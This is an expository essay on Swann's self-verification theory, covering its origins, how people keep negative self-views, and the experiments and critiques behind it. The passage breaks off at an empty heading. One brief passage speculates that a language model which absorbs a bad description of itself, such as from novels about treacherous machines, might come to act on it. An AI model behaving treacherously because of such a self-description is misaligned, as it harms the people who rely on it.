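# Self-verification theory and the persistence of negative or inaccurate self-views

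## What self-verification theory claims

Self-verification theory is a theory in social psychology whose central claim is that people want others to see them as they see themselves. William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, set it out in 1983. For example, a man who thinks of himself as a leader wants his colleagues to treat him as one. Swann applied the claim just as firmly to people who think of themselves as dull, incompetent or unlovable, which conflicts with the common assumption that everyone wants praise.

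In her memoir *Educated*, Tara Westover recalls a professor praising her. "Praise was a poison to me," she writes, and she wanted him to shout at her instead. Ashokkumar and Swann (2021), in *The Saboteur Within*, trace her reaction to years of abuse by her family, which had convinced her that she was worthless. Like nearly everyone, they argue, she wanted approval (even five-month-old babies prefer to look at smiling faces). The professor's praise satisfied that desire but frustrated her desire for him to see her as she saw herself.

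When someone has a good opinion of herself, a compliment satisfies both her desire for praise and her desire to have her self-view confirmed. Her enjoyment of it therefore doesn't show which motive is at work, as Swann points out in his encyclopedia entry *Self-Verification*. This is why so much of the research concerns people who think badly of themselves, for whom the two motives predict different behaviour.

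A self-view is a belief a person holds about herself, either about one trait ("I am shy") or about her overall worth. Self-esteem is her judgement of that overall worth, and Swann and Bosson (2010), in *Self and Identity*, count it as a self-view alongside beliefs about particular traits. Self-verification means seeking, eliciting or favouring information that confirms an existing self-view, whether that view is good or bad. Self-enhancement means seeking or favouring information that makes one look or feel better, whatever one already believes. Psychologists also recognise a motive of self-assessment, the wish for accurate information about oneself, however it turns out.

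A woman convinced that she is bad at mathematics would choose a different tutor depending on her motive. If her motive were self-enhancement, she would choose the tutor who will call her gifted. If it were self-verification, she would choose the one who has noticed how often she goes wrong, and if it were self-assessment, the one who sets the most informative test. Self-assessment would also make her most curious about the skills she is unsure of, whereas self-verification should be strongest for the weaknesses she is surest of.

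According to Swann (1997), in *The Trouble with Change*, people want their self-views confirmed whether or not those views are well founded, and whether they rest on something that happened last year or in the distant past. He distinguishes this desire from masochism, since people with low self-esteem feel torn about criticism rather than enjoying it. One participant with low self-esteem, choosing between two evaluators, said that the favourable opinion sounded good but that the critic seemed to know more about her.

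### Where the idea came from

Prescott Lecky, who lectured in psychology at Columbia University in the 1920s and 1930s, was the first to propose the core idea of self-verification theory. In *Self-Consistency*, published in 1945, four years after his death, he argued that people's overriding motive is to keep their ideas about themselves consistent with one another. He thought this explained why patients in therapy so often resist the changes they came for.

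The sociologists Charles Horton Cooley (1902) and George Herbert Mead (1934) held that people learn who they are by watching how others respond to them, a position known as symbolic interactionism. Erving Goffman (1959) extended this by comparing people to actors, who play an identity for one audience and drop it when the scene changes. Swann and Bosson report that social psychologists of the 1960s adopted Goffman's picture and with it the idea that people have a single goal, to win their audience's approval. Such an actor has no lasting self-view to protect, and so no reason to reject a compliment. A few writers of the same decade disagreed, most notably Paul Secord and Carl Backman (1965), who thought that people arrange their dealings with others to keep a stable self. During the 1970s other psychologists began to measure lasting self-views and show that they affect what people notice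 and remember.

Swann came to the subject through his graduate work with Mark Snyder on behavioural confirmation, the process by which one person's expectation about another draws out the expected behaviour. In their experiments, people grew aggressive when their partners believed them hostile, and sociable when their partners believed them extraverted. In *The self and identity negotiation* (2005), Swann recalls that some participants resisted the label and tried to change the other person's mind. He concluded that the targets of an expectation had views of their own to defend. His 1983 chapter, subtitled "Bringing Social Reality into Harmony with the Self", named their side of the process self-verification. In *Identity Negotiation* (1987), he described the theory as a synthesis and extension of the work of Lecky, Secord and Backman, and several others.

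### Why anyone would keep a bad self-view

In Swann's account, people form self-views because they need to know what to expect. A child watches what she does, how others react and how her performance compares with theirs, and gradually forms beliefs about what she is like. She uses these beliefs to predict how a stranger will respond to her and to decide what to attempt. Swann gives two kinds of reason why she would want to keep them, even the unpleasant ones.

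The epistemic reason is that many of a person's expectations depend on her beliefs about herself, so changing a central belief means reworking much of how she understands the world. Evidence that confirms her self-view reassures her that the world is as she thought, while contrary evidence suggests that she may have misread much more than one trait. Swann reports that people become anxious when they receive contrary evaluations they cannot easily dismiss.

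The pragmatic reason concerns other people. Someone who knows she cannot sing does not volunteer for a solo, and if she suddenly came to believe she could, she could humiliate herself. Her friends and colleagues also rely on her being a certain kind of person. If she changes abruptly, they no longer know how to deal with her, and the relationship may sour. Ashokkumar and Swann add an evolutionary version of this argument. They argue that natural selection would have favoured mechanisms that keep identities stable, because stable identities make relationships more harmonious, which makes it easier to divide up work.

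They illustrate both reasons with a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, a man whose memory loss was so severe that he had forgotten who he was. He did not know how to act towards people and could not keep up a meaningful relationship with anyone. The case is weak evidence for the theory because he had lost far more than his self-views. We can infer little from his trouble about what happens when a person with an intact memory learns that she is more likeable than she thought. The two reasons do show that wanting to keep a bad self-view need not be perverse. According to Swann, it hurts to confirm a low opinion of oneself, but it may hurt more not to.

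### How people keep a self-view in place

Swann's 1987 article divides the methods into things people do to their surroundings and things they do with the information that reaches them.

The most effective way for people to have their self-views confirmed is probably to choose company that already shares those views, since they will then seldom have to defend them. In laboratory studies, participants with negative self-views have often preferred to meet an evaluator who thought poorly of them. Outside the laboratory, Brett Pelham and Swann found a correlation of .65 between the appraisals people wanted from friends and the appraisals their friends held. This is a strong association, but it would also appear if people came to want whatever their friends already thought of them. People also choose settings. Lawrence Pervin and Donald Rubin reported in 1967 that students were happier at a college,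 and less likely to drop out, when its character suited their view of themselves. Swann concedes that this kind of selection is very hard to prove definitively. He adds that it is powerful if it does occur, because inertia keeps people in a marriage or contract once they have entered it, and they continue to receive confirming opinions without further effort.

People also display identity cues, such as clothes, posture, a car or a job title, which can show others, before anyone speaks, how to treat them. A cue works only if the person can control it and it fairly reliably produces the response they want.

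When people's choice of company and the cues they display don't lead others to confirm their self-views, they can still steer the conversation. Swann and Stephen Read (1981) had people who thought themselves likeable or dislikeable talk to a stranger. Those who thought themselves dislikeable drew the coldest reactions of all when they suspected that the stranger liked them. Apparently, they responded to this suspicion by trying to make the stranger like them less.

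People can also attend selectively to reactions they have already received. In another study, Swann and Read let participants read what they were told was someone's evaluation of them, though the remarks were vague enough to fit anybody. Participants who thought themselves likeable read for longer when they expected compliments, while those who thought themselves dislikeable read for longer when they expected criticism. After listening to a mixture of favourable and unfavourable remarks about themselves, participants also recalled more of the remarks that matched their self-view. Reid Hastie and Purohit Kumar, however, had reported in 1979 that people remember best the information that goes against their expectations. Swann replied that their design had mixed up expectation with the number of items of each kind, and that studies which avoided this mistake found better memory for confirming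 information.

Finally, people interpret evaluations in ways that support their self-views. They rate an evaluator as more perceptive when the evaluation matches their self-view, which for someone with low self-esteem means when it is negative. They also tend to attribute matching evaluations to their own characteristics and conflicting ones to the evaluator. As a result, people may overestimate how closely their friends' views of them match their own. Swann thinks this has a natural limit, because people who misread their friends badly enough will exasperate them and drive them away.

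Self-verification usually takes no effort. A person's friends, job and marriage may already reflect her opinion of herself, and Swann counts this as self-verification too, because she chose those people or taught them to see her as she sees herself. This may stretch the term. If it covers both living comfortably and deliberately struggling to be seen a certain way, it is harder to say what evidence would contradict the theory.

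### How a false belief can survive

The methods have more effect together than separately. Suppose a woman named Ruth wrongly believes that people find her boring. Of any twenty people who got to know her, fourteen would enjoy her company and six would not. (All figures here are invented.) She starts a new job. She eats lunch with two colleagues who talk over her, because she knows what to expect from them, and turns down invitations from a colleague who laughed at her jokes. She dresses to avoid notice. When someone takes an interest in her, she becomes uneasy, gives short answers and lets the conversation end. By the end of the month, she has had ten warm reactions and ten cool ones from people at work, whereas a representative sample would have included fourteen warm and six cool.

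When Ruth then thinks it over, she remembers eight of the cool reactions and five of the warm ones, but she puts three of the warm ones down to politeness. That leaves eight cool reactions and two warm ones, so 80 per cent of the evidence she reasons from is unfavourable, whereas a fair sample would have been 30 per cent unfavourable. Next month she chooses her lunch table based on this evidence.

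Ruth misled herself only in small ways that people do every day. She avoided an awkward lunch, forgot a few pleasant remarks and made allowances for good manners. But four reactions that would have been warm did turn cool, so a friend who asked around the office would half agree with her. Her belief about how colleagues respond to her has become more accurate, while her belief about what she is like to know remains false. Better reasoning about the month's evidence would not fully correct it.

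Swann's *Self-Verification* describes evidence for part of this loop. Mildly depressed college students were especially likely to ask their roommates for negative evaluations, and their asking made the roommates more inclined to belittle and reject them by the end of the semester.

Praise alone should therefore do Ruth little lasting good. Swann says that a self-view changes permanently only when the person reorganises how she sees herself and the people around her begin to treat her in line with the new view. He thinks the change most often starts with the other people. For example, when a graduate student joins the faculty, everyone begins to treat her differently, and her opinion of herself then changes too.

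### When the motive should be strong

According to Swann, how strongly people defend a self-view depends mainly on self-certainty, meaning how sure they are that the view is correct. The more certain they are, the more they rely on it to predict events and guide their conduct, and the more they lose if they give it up. When they are unsure, a single piece of disconfirming feedback (an evaluation that contradicts the self-view, whether positive or negative) may be enough to make them drop it. Swann therefore expects people who are unsure of a negative self-view to accept a compliment and benefit from it, and only those who are certain of it to resist.

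The importance of a self-view is a separate condition from how certain a person is of it. A woman may be quite certain that she cannot whistle and not care who knows it. She is more likely to defend a self-view that affects her goals and plans, such as a belief about whether she can lead a team.

The motive to confirm a self-view also depends on circumstances. Disconfirming feedback draws a person's attention to the self-view in question, as do decisions with lasting consequences, such as whom to marry or which career to enter. In Swann's 1997 account, everyone is drawn to praise at first, because recognising praise as pleasant takes almost no thought. People prefer confirmation only after they have called up their self-view and compared the praise with it. Later still, they may weigh costs and benefits and override both impulses. This sequence makes the theory easier to test, since it implies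 that people who are too hurried or distracted to make the comparison should prefer praise whatever they think of themselves. It also makes the theory more flexible, since a critic could complain that almost any reaction to praise will fit one of the three stages.

### What the theory is not

Self-verification is closely related to confirmation bias, the general tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. Swann draws on this bias, suggesting that people may seek confirming opinions of themselves partly because they find confirming evidence of any sort more trustworthy and easier to process. In a footnote he grants that in some cases self-verification is only a by-product. A person whose self-view has been shaken wants the most informative evidence and takes confirming evidence to be the most informative, so she verifies her self-view without any special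 motive to do so. The theory goes beyond confirmation bias in claiming that people have a stake in their self-views. This leads to predictions that do not all obviously follow from a bias in handling evidence. People should try to change how others see them and leave those they cannot persuade. They should also be willing to pay for confirmation, and Swann and Read found that participants would spend their own money to obtain it.

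Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts, or a thought and an action, conflict. In the classic experiments, researchers got participants to act against their attitudes, and many participants changed their attitudes to match. Swann and Bosson object that dissonance researchers who studied self-consistency usually ignored people's lasting self-views. These researchers made participants look foolish, watched them save face, and treated them as interchangeable. Swann's prediction depends on the participant's self-view, because a success that suits a confident person should disturb someone who is sure she is a failure. The two approaches are not entirely separate, though, since Swann cites Elliot Aronson, a leading dissonance theorist, among those who had already argued that people work to confirm their self-views.

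In behavioural confirmation, a person comes to fit an observer's belief about them, whereas in self-verification the observer comes to accept the person's self-view. Both can happen in one conversation, and Swann expects the result to depend largely on how certain each party is.

Machine-learning researchers also use "self-verification" for an unrelated technique in which a model checks its own answer for mistakes before giving it.

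Language models do, however, raise a question like those Swann asked about people, which is whether a bad self-description can affect conduct. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development, it learns to predict very large amounts of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers train it further, for instance on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds as an assistant with particular habits and values. The character it presents in its answers is called its persona. Its self-description is what it writes when asked what it is, and the term implies nothing about whether it has experiences or a self. Both stages shape that description, because the pretraining text includes a great deal of writing about AI, including novels about treacherous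 machines, and developers add their own account in post-training. If a model learns a bad description of itself, its conduct might come to match, much as Ruth's conduct at work came to match her low opinion of herself. But a program trained to continue text in character could behave that way without any wish to be seen accurately.

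## Laboratory choices between flattering and confirming feedback

In their 1981 studies, Swann and Read found that people who thought themselves likeable spent longer reading an evaluation when they expected it to be favourable, while people who thought themselves dislikeable spent longer when they expected it to be unfavourable. This difference is hard to explain without their self-views, because if criticism held attention simply by being alarming, both groups would have read for longer when they expected it. People also remembered more of the remarks that matched their self-view.

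Still, how long people read feedback and how well they remember it are weak evidence of what they want. Someone may linger over a harsh evaluation because she believes it, or remember it because it fits what she already thinks, without having wished to hear it. The conversation study gives better evidence of a motive, because the participants who thought themselves dislikeable put the stranger off most when they had a favourable impression to correct. Swann also reports that participants in one of the 1981 studies expected confirming information to teach them more about themselves, so some of them may have sought it only to learn.

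Later experiments gave people an explicit choice of what to hear about themselves or whom to meet.

### Questions about strengths and weaknesses

By the late 1980s psychologists had evidence that people seek praise and that some people seek criticism. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, proposed that everybody wants both praise and confirmation of their self-views, and satisfies both motives at once where possible by seeking praise for things they already believe they do well. The evidence could also be explained by assigning the motives to different people, with narcissists craving praise and people with low self-esteem lacking the usual desire for it. Swann and his colleagues objected that people with negative self-views who seek criticism feel just as bad as anyone else when they get it, which suggests that they want praise too.

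Feedback can both flatter people with low self-esteem and confirm their self-views only if they believe they do something well. To test whether they do, Swann and colleagues had 486 undergraduates rate themselves against other students of their age on intellectual ability, sport, looks, art and music, and social skill. The scale ran from 1 (the bottom 5 per cent) to 10 (the top 5 per cent), and a separate questionnaire measured overall self-esteem. Among the tenth of students with the lowest self-esteem, 80 per cent reported at least one strength. Among the tenth with the highest, 65 per cent reported at least one weakness. The five ratings correlated only weakly with one another, at about .2, so students who rated themselves low in one area did not necessarily do so in others.

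For their first experiment, the researchers recruited 43 women from an introductory psychology course who had high or low confidence in social situations. They later dropped one who had misunderstood the instructions. Each woman answered questions about herself while an experimenter typed her answers into a computer that, he said, would analyse her personality. The computer made noises for 17 seconds and then printed follow-up questions that the researchers had written beforehand. The experimenter told her she would have time to see only part of the analysis and asked which parts she wanted most. She ranked the five traits by how much she wanted to hear about each. For every trait, she also chose two questions from a list of six for the computer to answer. Three invited praise, such as "What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?", and three invited criticism, such as "In the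 area of sports, what is this person's largest problem?"

The main analysis covers the 20 women who saw a clear strength and a clear weakness in themselves, scoring at least 6 on their best trait and at most 4 on their worst. When they ranked the traits they wanted to hear about, half put their best trait first and 55 per cent put their worst trait last. Women with low self-esteem also preferred to hear about their best trait. This preference looks like self-enhancement, but when the women chose questions about their worst trait, they picked more critical questions than flattering ones (an average of 1.25 against 0.75). For their best trait, they picked more flattering questions than critical ones (1.30 against 0.70). Their overall self-esteem made no detectable difference to the kind of question they chose.

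The difference between the two traits was statistically significant (p = .017, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 17 times in 1,000). The preference for criticism of the worst trait alone fell just short of the usual .05 threshold (p = .056). That preference disappeared when Swann and colleagues included all 42 women, who on average chose one flattering and one critical question about their worst trait. They point out that for 29 per cent of the full sample, even the "worst" trait was a strength. This explanation is reasonable, but it limits the finding to people with a distinctly low opinion of themselves in some respect. Swann and colleagues accept this limit and note that people with only slightly negative self-views showed no preference for criticism in earlier research either.

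The questions themselves may have added to the effect. A woman who believes she has no talent for sport might skip the question about her greatest asset because she expects the answer to be empty, even if she has no wish for confirmation.

Asking a computer for criticism also carries no social risk. In a second experiment, Swann and colleagues told 48 pairs of first-year roommates that they would give each other the requested feedback at the end of the semester. Again, the students most wanted to hear about their best trait and asked for praise of their strengths and criticism of their weaknesses. But this result may be based on few of them. The paper's tally of participants' best traits includes only ten people from this experiment, apparently because only ten of the 96 had self-views extreme enough for the main analysis.

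The third experiment examined which evaluators people prefer to meet. Groups of four students of the same sex, who had never met, introduced themselves and rated one another on one trait each. The experimenter collected the ratings and handed back false ones. Each student received a high score on his or her best trait from one evaluator, an equally high score on his or her worst trait from another, and a low score on the worst trait from the third, which exactly matched the student's own rating. The 26 students in the analysis, 13 men and 13 women, then said which evaluator they would rather meet in each of three pairings.

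| Pairing | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for best trait, or criticism of worst trait | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Praise for best trait, or praise for worst trait | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Criticism of worst trait, or praise for worst trait | 61.5% | 38.5% |

When both evaluators offered equal praise, most students preferred the one whose praise they could believe, although they may also have liked meeting someone who had noticed their best trait. Only the last pairing sets the two motives directly against each other, and the evidence from it is thin. Sixteen of the 26 students (61.5 per cent) preferred the critic, but a fair coin tossed 26 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Swann and colleagues tested how strong the students' preferences were, rather than how many chose each evaluator, and obtained p = .069.

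The three experiments suggest that the desires for praise and confirmation are compatible when people can choose the subject. Someone with low self-esteem can ask about her singing and hear praise she believes. When the subject is a weakness, she has to choose between praise and confirmation, and her view of that trait predicts her choice better than her overall self-esteem does. The same women asked for both praise and criticism within a few minutes, which counts against dividing people into praise-seekers and criticism-seekers. Swann and colleagues do not specify how negative or certain a self-view must be before people prefer confirmation to praise. They also concede that self-verification theory cannot explain the first row of the table, where both evaluators confirmed a self-view and students preferred the one who praised them.

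Another reason for caution is that in all three experiments, most participants (77 to 100 per cent) named sport or the arts as their worst trait. Hearing that they are bad at drawing hurts most students only a little, so we can't assume that they would be as ready to hear that they are bad company.

### Choosing the critic, and saying why

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992), in *Why People Self-Verify*, had participants choose between an evaluator with a favourable impression of them and one with an unfavourable impression. Participants with negative self-views could not avoid the conflict between flattering and confirming feedback by picking an evaluator who had praised some other trait. Participants with positive self-views preferred to meet the favourable evaluator, and those with negative self-views preferred to meet the unfavourable one.

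The researchers wanted to find out why people choose partners who agree with them. Advocates of the rival view held that people do so because they hope it will make them feel good. This easily explains why a confident person would pick an admirer. Someone's choice of a critic is harder to explain this way, but she might, for example, expect to disappoint the admirer and want to avoid the embarrassment. Self-verification theory holds that she picks the critic because she wants to know what to expect. To compare these explanations, the researchers ran two studies of what people said spontaneously while choosing.

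Participants with positive self-views showed signs of both motives, as expected, since the same person offered them praise and confirmation. Epistemic reasons, which concern whether the evaluator had got them right, best explained the choices of participants with negative self-views. The participant who thought the critic seemed to know more about her was in this study. Swann also quotes her as saying that she liked the favourable evaluation but was not sure it was correct, which is why she chose the critic.

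People who chose critics also expected to get on smoothly with them, which is the pragmatic reason in Swann's theory, and they rarely mentioned self-improvement. Both claims come from an article on Knowledge (XXG), a weaker source because it is apparently a copy of Wikipedia.

Remarks like these are better evidence than a questionnaire filled in afterwards, because people make them before they have a decision to defend. But they don't directly show what caused the choice. A person can be drawn to the critic for some other reason, such as a gloomy mood, and find a respectable argument for it as she talks, since "He seems to know me" is easier to say to an experimenter than "I don't deserve the nice one".

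Swann says that more than a dozen replications, in different laboratories and with varied methods, have found that people with negative self-views seek unfavourable feedback and partners. Men and women do so equally, and it makes no difference whether the self-view concerns one quality, such as intelligence, or overall worth. Swann is an author of four of the five papers he cites as examples, so they are less independent than "different laboratories" suggests. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) found the preference especially common among depressed participants, 82 per cent of whom chose unfavourable feedback.

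### Does the critic offer something else?

Someone with a low opinion of herself might choose a critic for reasons other than wanting to keep that opinion, most obviously because he seems perceptive. The remark about the evaluator who "seems to know more about me" fits this explanation well. Swann and colleagues reply that people seek confirming feedback as well as confirming partners. In the 1989 computer experiment, the same machine was to answer every question, so a woman could not get a more perceptive judge by asking about her problems rather than her assets. Women with a clear weakness still tended to ask about their problems.

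So people can prefer criticism without thinking its source more perceptive, although perceptiveness may still add to the critic's appeal when they choose between evaluators. The two motives are hard to separate in that case, because a man who believes he is dull judges an evaluator's insight by his own opinion of himself, and anyone who calls him dull will seem perceptive. The 1989 paper describes self-verification as seeking "subjectively accurate" feedback, which comes close to saying that people want a judge they think is right. The theory adds that they want one for the sake of predictability. People who wanted accurate judges for other reasons would make the same choice, and only the reasons they give aloud help to tell the two explanations apart.

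Participants may also have been drawn to the critic because of similarity. People tend to like those who share their opinions, and a participant with a negative self-view shares at least that opinion with the critic. This could explain some choices of partner, but it does much less to explain which questions people put to a computer, because they were not choosing someone to interact with. A direct test would keep the evaluator's verdict the same and vary how much he agreed with the participant on other topics, such as politics or music.

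People might also want criticism in order to improve, and the questions in the computer experiment seem well suited to this, since knowing one's largest problem at sport is a first step towards fixing it. But someone intent on improvement should have been most eager to hear about her worst trait, and only 5 per cent of the women ranked it first. Swann and colleagues add that people are more inclined to confirm the self-views they are sure of, whereas someone trying to reduce her uncertainty would ask about those she is unsure of. They still think it likely that people with low self-esteem sometimes ask about their weaknesses in order to improve.

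Finally, a participant might choose the critic only to avoid the admirer, whose good opinion she expects to lose. Swann, Richard Wenzlaff and Romin Tafarodi (1992) tested this by also letting participants choose a different experiment, where they would meet neither evaluator. Swann reports that people still preferred the partner who saw them as they saw themselves. This is more direct evidence against the objection than the reasons participants gave aloud, because it comes from what people chose when they could avoid both evaluators.

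### Praise when there is no time to think

If people choose a critic because they have compared his opinion with their own, they should not choose him when they can't make the comparison. Swann, Gregory Hixon, Alan Stein-Seroussi and Daniel Gilbert tested this in 1990 by asking participants to choose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. Some had to choose in a hurry, and others had to rehearse a phone number while choosing, which left them less attention for thinking. Under these conditions, even people with negative self-views tended to choose the favourable evaluator. People with negative self-views who had time and attention to spare chose the unfavourable one.

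The result fits Swann's view that people like praise at once and compare it with their self-view only afterwards. A woman rehearsing a phone number can still take in "she seems charming", but she has trouble checking whether it is true of her, so she acts on her first reaction. For someone with a positive self-view, the comparison would only have supported the compliment, so losing it should change little.

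Participants with negative self-views leaned towards the admiring evaluator when they were hurried or distracted. Carelessness would be a simpler explanation, but careless choices would have split them roughly evenly between the evaluators. Once the distraction was over, participants also reversed their earlier choices and picked the evaluator who confirmed their self-view. This reversal is hard to explain by saying that some people simply like criticism.

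Participants who have time to think may also consider whether choosing the admirer looks vain, or what the experimenter hopes to find. A general rule of modesty would push everyone towards the critic, but in the 1992 study participants with positive self-views still preferred the admirer. Modesty would have to affect only those who already thought badly of themselves, and in them it would hardly differ from doubting that they deserve the praise. The 1990 experiment does not show what people do during the extra time, but the reasons participants gave aloud suggest that those with negative self-views spend at least some of it asking whether the praise is correct.

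This also affects how we should read the think-aloud studies. Talking through a decision slows it down and encourages the speaker to compare each evaluation with her opinion of herself. If the 1990 result is right, people are most likely to choose a critic under these conditions. A larger share of people could therefore choose a critic in a laboratory, with two opinions in front of them and no distractions, than at a noisy party. But many important decisions about other people allow time for thought, and for those, laboratory results may be the better guide.

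The sequence would also help explain why people who ask for criticism suffer when they get it. Being told that they are awkward is unpleasant immediately, and agreeing with the remark later does not cancel that first reaction. These results do not test Swann's proposed last stage, in which people weigh costs and benefits, because hurry and distraction would interfere with that stage too.

### What a single choice leaves open

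Participants in these experiments chose between strangers they had met briefly or not at all, whose opinions of them were short and often invented. Choosing the critic risked at most an uncomfortable conversation. A woman might accept that to talk to someone who seemed to understand her, but still not want to live with him. A choice between two evaluators also doesn't measure how much she wants to talk to either of them. The 1989 experimenters did ask how strong the preference was. When participants chose between criticism and praise of their worst trait, the average was 4.08 on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5.

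The researchers also measured self-views rather than manipulating them. People who think badly of themselves differ from others in many ways, including how often others have rejected them, and any of these differences might make them more willing to hear from a critic. The 1989 study partly avoids this problem by comparing each person's choices about a strength with their choices about a weakness. The 1992 study does not avoid it, because it compares different people's choices between two evaluators.

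Swann and colleagues suspected that everyday life would be harder on people with low self-esteem than their experiments were. In the laboratory, a student could ask about only her best trait, but outside it, almost everyone she meets will form an opinion of how likeable or sociable she is, whether she asks or not. Swann and Pelham had also found that friends who think badly of someone on one trait tend to think badly of her in general. Swann and colleagues therefore expected that a person with many negative self-views would seldom meet anyone who saw both her faults and her one real talent, and would usually have to choose between people who thought well of her overall and people who did not.

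## Experiments on resisting and accepting contrary feedback

People cannot always choose whose opinion of them they hear. If a colleague tells a forceful woman that she seems timid, she can dispute the remark, decide that he is a poor judge of people, or begin to wonder whether he is right. In the early 1980s psychologists had conflicting evidence about how easily people change their minds about themselves. Participants in laboratory studies readily changed how they rated themselves after receiving surprising feedback. But as Swann pointed out in 1987, therapists often failed to change a client's self-view after months of work, and psychologists who followed people for as long as 35 years found that their self-views stayed stable.

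### Correcting a mistaken impression

Swann and Craig Hill (1982) suspected that the laboratory studies had produced change by preventing people from answering back. An experimenter would typically give someone a surprising verdict on her personality, then ask her to rate herself before she could reply. Swann and Hill let some participants reply. Each participant played a game with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters, and the two took turns as leader and assistant. During a break, the experimenter asked which of them would like to lead the next set of games. The partner then remarked that the participant seemed dominant or, in other cases, submissive.

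Participants mostly let the partner's remark pass when it matched their self-view, but reacted strongly when they disagreed with it. Those who saw themselves as dominant became particularly dominant after the partner called them submissive, and those who saw themselves as submissive became especially submissive after being called dominant.

Other participants heard the same kind of remark but did not interact with the partner again. All participants then rated their own dominance, and the ratings shifted only among those who had no chance to refute the remark.

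A dominant person who objects to being called submissive may simply feel insulted, so the submissive participants provide a better test of self-verification. Participants who thought themselves dominant mostly accepted the description when the partner called them dominant. This suggests that the submissive participants didn't back down just because they took "dominant" as a polite way of calling them bossy and wanted to be well-mannered. If they had, the dominant participants should have backed down too.

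It is less clear why resisting protected the self-view. Participants may have felt they had set the partner straight, or they may have noticed how readily they were giving way and concluded that they were submissive after all. If people judge themselves by what they have just done, getting them to behave differently should change their self-views, an idea Swann later used.

In 1986 Swann and Hill tested how contradicting people's self-views affects their thinking. They gave people who saw themselves as emotional or unemotional a "diagnosis", supposedly written by a student clinician, that agreed or disagreed with their self-view. A comparison group received no diagnosis. Participants then went to another room for what they thought was a separate experiment, where they decided whether various adjectives described them while the experimenter secretly timed their answers. Those who had received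 a contrary diagnosis answered faster than the others, but only for adjectives related to emotion. According to Swann, the contradiction had brought the disputed self-view to mind, which made it more likely to guide what the person did next. This would explain why participants in the 1982 study acted most in character just after someone had misjudged them.

### When the other person is also sure

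Some participants in the 1982 game resisted more than others. Swann and Ely (1984) thought self-certainty might explain the difference, and they tested it against the certainty of someone who held the opposite opinion. They recruited people who were either certain or uncertain of how extraverted they were. Each then met an interviewer whom the experimenters had led to expect the opposite of the participant's self-view. For example, an interviewer expecting an introvert might ask a participant what she dislikes about loud parties, which makes it awkward for her to say she loves them.

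As Swann describes the results, participants who were unsure of their self-view tended to show behavioural confirmation if the interviewer was highly certain, answering as the interviewer expected even though this contradicted their self-view. Participants who were certain of their self-view resisted the questions, and the interviewers eventually revised their expectations.

Honesty can explain some of this resistance without any special motive. A woman who knows that she enjoys parties will probably say so when asked what she dislikes about them, even if she doesn't care what the questioner thinks of her. But honesty alone doesn't explain why participants in the 1982 game exaggerated the quality in dispute. Swann and Ely also selected people who already differed in certainty, rather than making some of them more certain. People who are sure that they are extraverted may also be more extraverted,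 and would then find the interviewer's questions further from the truth.

Marecek and Mettee (1972) told people with low self-esteem that they had succeeded at a task and then observed their later performance. Those who were unsure of their low opinion of themselves tried to do well, while those who were sure of it did poorly. Swann concludes that the people who did poorly were protecting their belief in their own incompetence.

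These people scored worse, but Swann has to infer why. In a 2005 study by Joanne Wood and colleagues, which Ashokkumar and Swann describe, people with low self-esteem said that success made them anxious and concerned. Anxiety can hurt people's performance even when they don't intend to fail. Even so, something about success seems to have troubled the participants who were sure of their low opinion of themselves but not those who were unsure of it, as Swann's theory predicts.

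### Believing the critic and feeling worse

People who resist praise may still enjoy it. In 1975 the psychologist Sidney Shrauger proposed that what people think of an evaluation depends on whether it matches their self-view, while how they feel about it depends on whether it is favourable. The studies he relied on had each measured only one kind of reaction. In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), Swann, Griffin and colleagues measured both kinds in the same people.

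The researchers recruited 106 students and later dropped five who had become suspicious. All had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a larger group on a questionnaire about social confidence. Each student read aloud passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later, the experimenter brought in a handwritten evaluation the researchers had prepared beforehand. Some students read that they seemed socially self-confident and comfortable around people they didn't know well, while others read that they seemed anxious and had doubts about their social competence.

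The students then filled in questionnaires about the evaluation and their mood. Higher numbers in the table mean that they found the evaluation more accurate and the evaluator more competent, felt better, or liked the evaluator more.

| Average rating | Positive self-view, praised | Positive self-view, criticised | Negative self-view, praised | Negative self-view, criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
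| Accuracy of the evaluation (5–45) | 32.45 | 10.50 | 20.62 | 29.22 |
| Competence of the evaluator (4–36) | 26.29 | 12.11 | 18.19 | 22.47 |
| Mood (0–89) | 67.09 | 55.05 | 59.85 | 51.97 |
| Liking for the evaluator | 12.90 | 7.00 | 12.92 | 10.07 |

Students with negative self-views thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise, and that the evaluator who gave it was more competent. But like the confident students, they felt worse after criticism. Among the students with negative self-views, those who read praise also liked the evaluator more than those who read criticism did. This helps explain why someone would choose to meet a critic they like less, since they can still consider the critic a better judge.

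Swann and colleagues concluded that no single system settles disagreements between people's thoughts and feelings. In their account, emotional reactions depend on whether a remark is threatening and come before the slower comparison of the remark with the self-view. They suggested that self-verification theory should cover thoughts and behaviour but not feelings.

The order of the questionnaires provides some support for this account. When students reported their mood first, average mood differed by almost 15 points between praise and criticism. When they judged the evaluation first, the difference was only 5 points. Their judgements of accuracy did not depend on the order. The bad mood may have faded with time, or judging the evaluation may have weakened it, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

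The accuracy ratings are weaker evidence of a motive than they appear to be. Anyone who believes she is awkward must, to be consistent, think a description of her as awkward is more accurate than one of her as poised, even if she longs to hear the opposite. The students' negative self-views may also have been partly right. Two observers who watched the speeches rated the students with positive self-views as more sociable and self-confident than the others, and guessed who had high self-esteem more often than chance would predict.

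Most of the students in the "negative" group didn't think very badly of themselves. Their average on the social confidence questionnaire was 46, only two points below the midpoint of the scale. Swann and colleagues suggest this is why these students distinguished less sharply between the two evaluations than the confident students did. Neither evaluation fits very well for someone who considers herself slightly below average.

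The researchers also measured how certain the students were of their self-views, and certainty made no difference to any of the reactions. This result fits poorly with a theory in which self-certainty largely determines how hard people defend a self-view. Certainty may affect what people do about a contradiction more than whether they believe it. The students in this experiment could only fill in questionnaires, whereas Swann and Ely's participants could argue.

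### Reactions that people do not report

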